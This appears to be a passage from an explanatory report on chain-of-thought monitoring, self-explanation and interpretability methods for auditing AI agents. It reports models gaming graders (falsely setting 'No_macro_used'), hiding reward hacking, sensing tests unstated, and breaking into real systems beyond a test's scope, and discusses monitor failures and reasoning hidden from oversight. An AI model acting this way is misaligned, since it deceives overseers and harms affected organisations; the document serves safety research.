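In 2025 Emmons and colleagues replied to the discouraging hint results, which Bürger and colleagues summarise. A model can pick the option a professor has recommended before it writes anything, in which case the text that follows only justifies the choice after the fact. But when a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to use the text to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues argued that the reasoning becomes monitorable in such tasks, and their own experiments supported this.

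Bürger and colleagues tested the claim in October 2026 with problems that the model could hardly ever solve without reasoning. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using details such as a patient's age, sex and blood values. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis straight away. Then they removed one detail, generated a thousand or more new reasoning texts and compared the success rates. If p₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the detail and p₀ the chance without it, the detail must have influenced at least

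(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the model is right 40 per cent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 32 per cent when it doesn't, the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. Reasoning that accounts for the answers should then cite the patient's sex at least that often.

The actual minimum was 19 per cent for the patient's sex and 24 per cent for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The reasoning almost never used either as an argument.

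Details such as the patient's sex seem to have affected the answer mostly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, though the reasoning never gave them as reasons. The model might instead have needed the written reasoning only for part of the task, such as converting units, and taken account of the patient's sex separately at the end. To test this, the team took reasoning written without the detail, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, then added the detail to the prompt and had the model answer at once. This reproduced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for thyroxine.

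The experiments covered harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Bürger and colleagues still expect written reasoning to be revealing when the behaviour of interest itself takes many sequential steps to work out, which is probably the situation Emmons and colleagues tested. On that view, a complicated plan is more likely to show up in the text than a slight preference. If the order of the search results tipped the choice of train, that influence would be harder to see than a complicated plan.

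### Five conditions for monitoring

Whether anyone can oversee an agent by reading its reasoning depends on more than faithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions and, for each, something that developers should report:

| What must hold | What developers should report |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and has to do so for complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text, with relevant details of the model's design |
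| People can read the text | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the actual computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading the text works better than watching the agent's actions alone | Detection rates with and without the text |

Models are becoming less reliant on written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) reported that, on simple artificial tasks, several leading models did useful computation that left no readable trace in their output. The paper does not claim that this would defeat a monitor in realistic conditions.

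OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests, OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains legible.

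The written reasoning may also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents, which includes plain-language translations next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The text may justify an answer the model has already reached. Writing it may help the model compute something the words don't describe. The wording may also carry information that an ordinary reader doesn't notice. Hint experiments test only for after-the-fact justification, so Davies and Bearman ask for a set of tests instead of a single score.

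A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". For DeepSeek-14B, they agreed with the human label 42 per cent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. In one case, all three approved a claim about a memory error that two human reviewers rejected because the error could not occur. There was some evidence that this reasoning was connected to the answers, since changing the model's internal state along a direction linked to one of the stated steps had altered some of its verdicts, but the judges could not reliably tell good analysis from bad.

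In another experiment by the same team, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed an answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful. The last condition in the table therefore requires a comparison with monitoring actions alone.

Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such comparisons, but that each reports only partly on the other four conditions. Their tests also differ too much to compare directly, and outsiders mostly can't repeat them without the raw reasoning. People who see only a provider's summary are in a weaker position still, because summarising can remove the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor would need, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, as Li and colleagues note.

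Monitoring a model's written reasoning can still be useful where the conditions hold. OpenAI has said that if its monitoring system had been running at the time, it would probably have caught a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Asking the chatbot afterwards

A user who can't see the reasoning can still ask, "Why did you recommend the €25 ticket?" The question starts a new model call, whose prompt contains the conversation and perhaps the earlier reasoning, but no other record of how the model chose the ticket. The model writes a plausible explanation from this text, and a different model given the same conversation might write a similar one. Grok's remark about a "rogue employee" was an explanation of this kind.

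A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be inaccurate even for a simple sum. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the rough size of the total while others worked on the exact calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave an explanation that didn't match these processes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that these explanations, like other outputs, can change from one attempt to the next, and that models tend to agree with the user. A leading question such as "Was it because the other train left too early?" is therefore a poor way to find out the model's reason.

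A model may have some advantage over an outsider in explaining its own answers. The same trained network produces both the answer and the explanation, so whatever influenced the answer may also influence the explanation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report should count as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. This would exclude lucky guesses and facts about itself that the model learned in training.

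Several studies have found such an advantage. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations of its answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its later behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which models learned a hidden rule or policy from examples and could sometimes describe it. In one of them, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Training can improve models' ability to describe what they have learned.

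*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a less encouraging result from a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned. The paper calls the evidence mixed on whether models know things about themselves that outside observers don't.

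The most direct experiments change something inside the model and test whether it can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes detected when researchers had added the internal pattern for a concept to their computation. It concludes that models can describe their own states accurately, but not consistently.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows introspection. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and nobody directly altered its internal state. Four downloadable models often reported tampering in this case too, even though their instructions explained the difference. The models seemed to detect something unusual but could not identify its source. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models from the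 original experiment. They also re-examined studies in which models had to predict labels computed from their own internal states, and found that a simple program with access only to the input text predicted the labels at least as well.

These findings are compatible because a model can predict its own future choices better than average without being able to observe how it made a particular one. Its explanation is therefore a reasonable source of ideas to test. If the chatbot replies that it passed over the €19 ticket because of the 5.40 departure, a developer can change the time in the saved search results to 9.40 and repeat the final call a few dozen times with each version. If the model recommends the €25 ticket just as often with the later time, the early departure was not the reason.

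## What can be read from the model's internal computation

If the model recommends the €25 ticket just as often when the cheaper train leaves at 9.40, the developer has ruled out one explanation, but the order of the search results, a line in the system prompt or something from training could still be responsible. A developer who runs a downloadable model can also look at the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and choosing each token.

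### Activations

The computation starts by turning every token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. The list then passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, one component, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second, a small neural network, processes the result. Both add to the list instead of replacing it. If h(l) is the list on entering layer l, then

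h(l + 1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the contribution of attention and m(l) that of the small network. At the first layer the list encodes little more than which token it came from. After the last, a fixed table of numbers converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sampling does the rest. The numbers in between are called activations.

A model with 60 layers that each produce a list of 5,000 numbers per token computes 300,000 such numbers per token, or about 12 billion for a run of 40,900 tokens. None of them is labelled, and no particular number stands for "the user wants the cheapest ticket". No part of the network is reserved for the system prompt.

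Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the usual explanation for this in *Circuit Tracing*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons (the units of those small networks), so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. The interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in 2026, arguing that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In its tests, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work convincing but points out that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

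### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Suppose the developer wants to detect whether the model is treating a train as too early. They collect activations from several hundred prompts, label each one "too early" or "fine", and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. From then on an activation goes in and a probability comes out. The arithmetic is so cheap that a probe can read every token of a run.

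But a probe can test only for a property its developer thought to look for, and it needs labelled examples. It may also detect something that merely accompanied the label. For instance, if most of the early trains in the examples were also cheap, the probe may detect low fares instead of early trains. And a simple weighted sum can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

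Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information. The departure time is in the prompt, so the activations probably encode it whether or not it affects the choice of ticket. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations, which they call steering, and see if the choice of ticket changes.

### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

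A feature dictionary doesn't need a question in advance. A training program looks through a huge number of activations for a set of recurring patterns, called features, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any one activation:

h ≈ s(1)·d(1) + s(2)·d(2) + …,

where each d is a feature, each s is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. An activation goes in, and a short list of active features comes out. A person or another model then has to name each feature by reading the passages in which it is active.

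Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used such features to explain some odd wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they turned the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The researchers call the result preliminary, but it is better causal evidence than a probe could give, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

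Ameisen and colleagues went further and linked features into an attribution graph, a diagram of influences that runs from the input tokens to a single output token. They first trained a substitute for the model's small networks, built entirely from features, of which the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. For each prompt they then added corrections so that the substitute produced exactly the same output as the original. The influence of feature i on feature j is

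A(i → j) = s(i) × w(i → j),

the strength of the first feature times the weight of the connection between them.

In one example, a small test model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and the three paths meet at a feature for writing "DAG".

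The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph, probably because it affected where the model's attention went. The method takes attention as given, so it shows which information moved from one token to another but not why. For many prompts the reason is the main thing to explain, and the team has since extended the method to cover it.

Without the corrections, the test model's substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts picked to exclude very easy predictions. The substitute may therefore reach the same output by a different route, so the team also suppresses features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph. Graphs are also hard to read. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the features but loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, and what remains can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.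 The team estimated that only about 25 per cent of prompts gave a satisfying insight, a figure repeated in Knowledge Atlas, a set of online research notes.

The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds 36 and 59 came from this method.

### Turning activations into words

The strongest results of 2026 come from methods whose output is ordinary language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation alters the last layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a table J, and the lens is then

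lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where norm rescales the list, W is the model's own table for producing token scores and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In an example closer to an agent's work, Anthropic found "injection" and "fake" while Claude was reading search results that contained a hidden attempt to manipulate it.

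The lens works only for concepts that fit in one token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest data, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the original lens will be useful but limited in investigations, mainly as a source of hypotheses.

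Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version ĥ close to the original h, and the score is

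1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and the team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, the user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log would show the mismatch but not how it came about. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's result.

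In another case, the instructions for a training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its code setting "No_macro_used" to true. According to the descriptions, this line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but nothing in the model's written output indicated that.

These descriptions can be wrong because the autoencoder's training rewards only reconstruction, not truth. They regularly include made-up details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anyone with the prompt can catch that kind of error, but a false claim about the model's reasons is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers treat the descriptions as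 leads and check them by other means.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of how much the method helps an investigator. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent then had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. Most audits failed even with the autoencoder, although the model had only one planted motive.

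### Eight thousand tokens in one short run

An agent that makes 20 calls and writes 400 tokens in each generates 8,000 tokens. Each token comes from a separate pass through all the model's layers, and an attribution graph explains only one token. If an analyst needed an hour per graph, analysing the whole run would take about four years of full-time work, and most of the graphs would probably not give a satisfying account.

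In practice, an investigator would graph only the important tokens, such as the "25" in the recommendation. But by then the model has already written that the €19 train leaves too early, and the graph may just lead back to that sentence. A graph can include features from earlier tokens, but it takes the tokens as given. To explain why the model wrote the sentence, the investigator would need more graphs, and those may lead back to something the model wrote three calls earlier.

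Autoencoders have a similar problem. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing all 8,000 generated tokens at just one layer would take four million tokens. The agent also read instructions and tool results, which have activations too. The last prompt in the earlier 20-call example had 40,500 tokens, and describing all of them at one layer would take about 20 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of transcript. A probe could cover the whole run with little computation, but only if the investigator already knew what to look for.

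### Internal methods applied to agent runs

Researchers have dealt with this by sampling. To estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls, and used the autoencoder to describe the activation at each token. A language model then graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

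By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, where it never wrote down any such suspicion. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The figure exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written text.

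The percentages are useful for comparing sets of transcripts, but they depend on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens. In a simulation where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than reading the text did, because the model's remark about being tested was a small part of a long response and the random sample often missed it. An investigator who relies on random samples could also miss a single decisive moment in a long run.

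Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To check for further cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

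That search used only text. To study the seven runs that made up the incidents themselves, Anthropic analysed activations and sampled repeatedly from the transcripts, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports another Anthropic investigation, into tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic studied one of the nine transcripts in depth and reviewed the other eight.

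Work of this kind has changed interpretability researchers' priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from mainly seeking a full understanding of the mechanisms inside models to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misbehaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

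One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, investigators will have to rely more on internal methods, which so far can closely examine only small parts of a run.

### Who can use these methods

All of these methods require the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Users of ChatGPT and Claude, and developers who call those models through an API, have neither. They can rerun an agent with a changed prompt, but they can't suppress a feature or train a probe.

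People who run downloadable models can do both. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for producing attribution graphs of popular open models, and the company has since released autoencoders for several of them. Training a new autoencoder takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized Google model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. An explanation of what Gemma did also doesn't show why Claude or GPT-6 did something similar.

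Outsiders studying a closed model depend on what the provider publishes or lets them examine. After finding the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.
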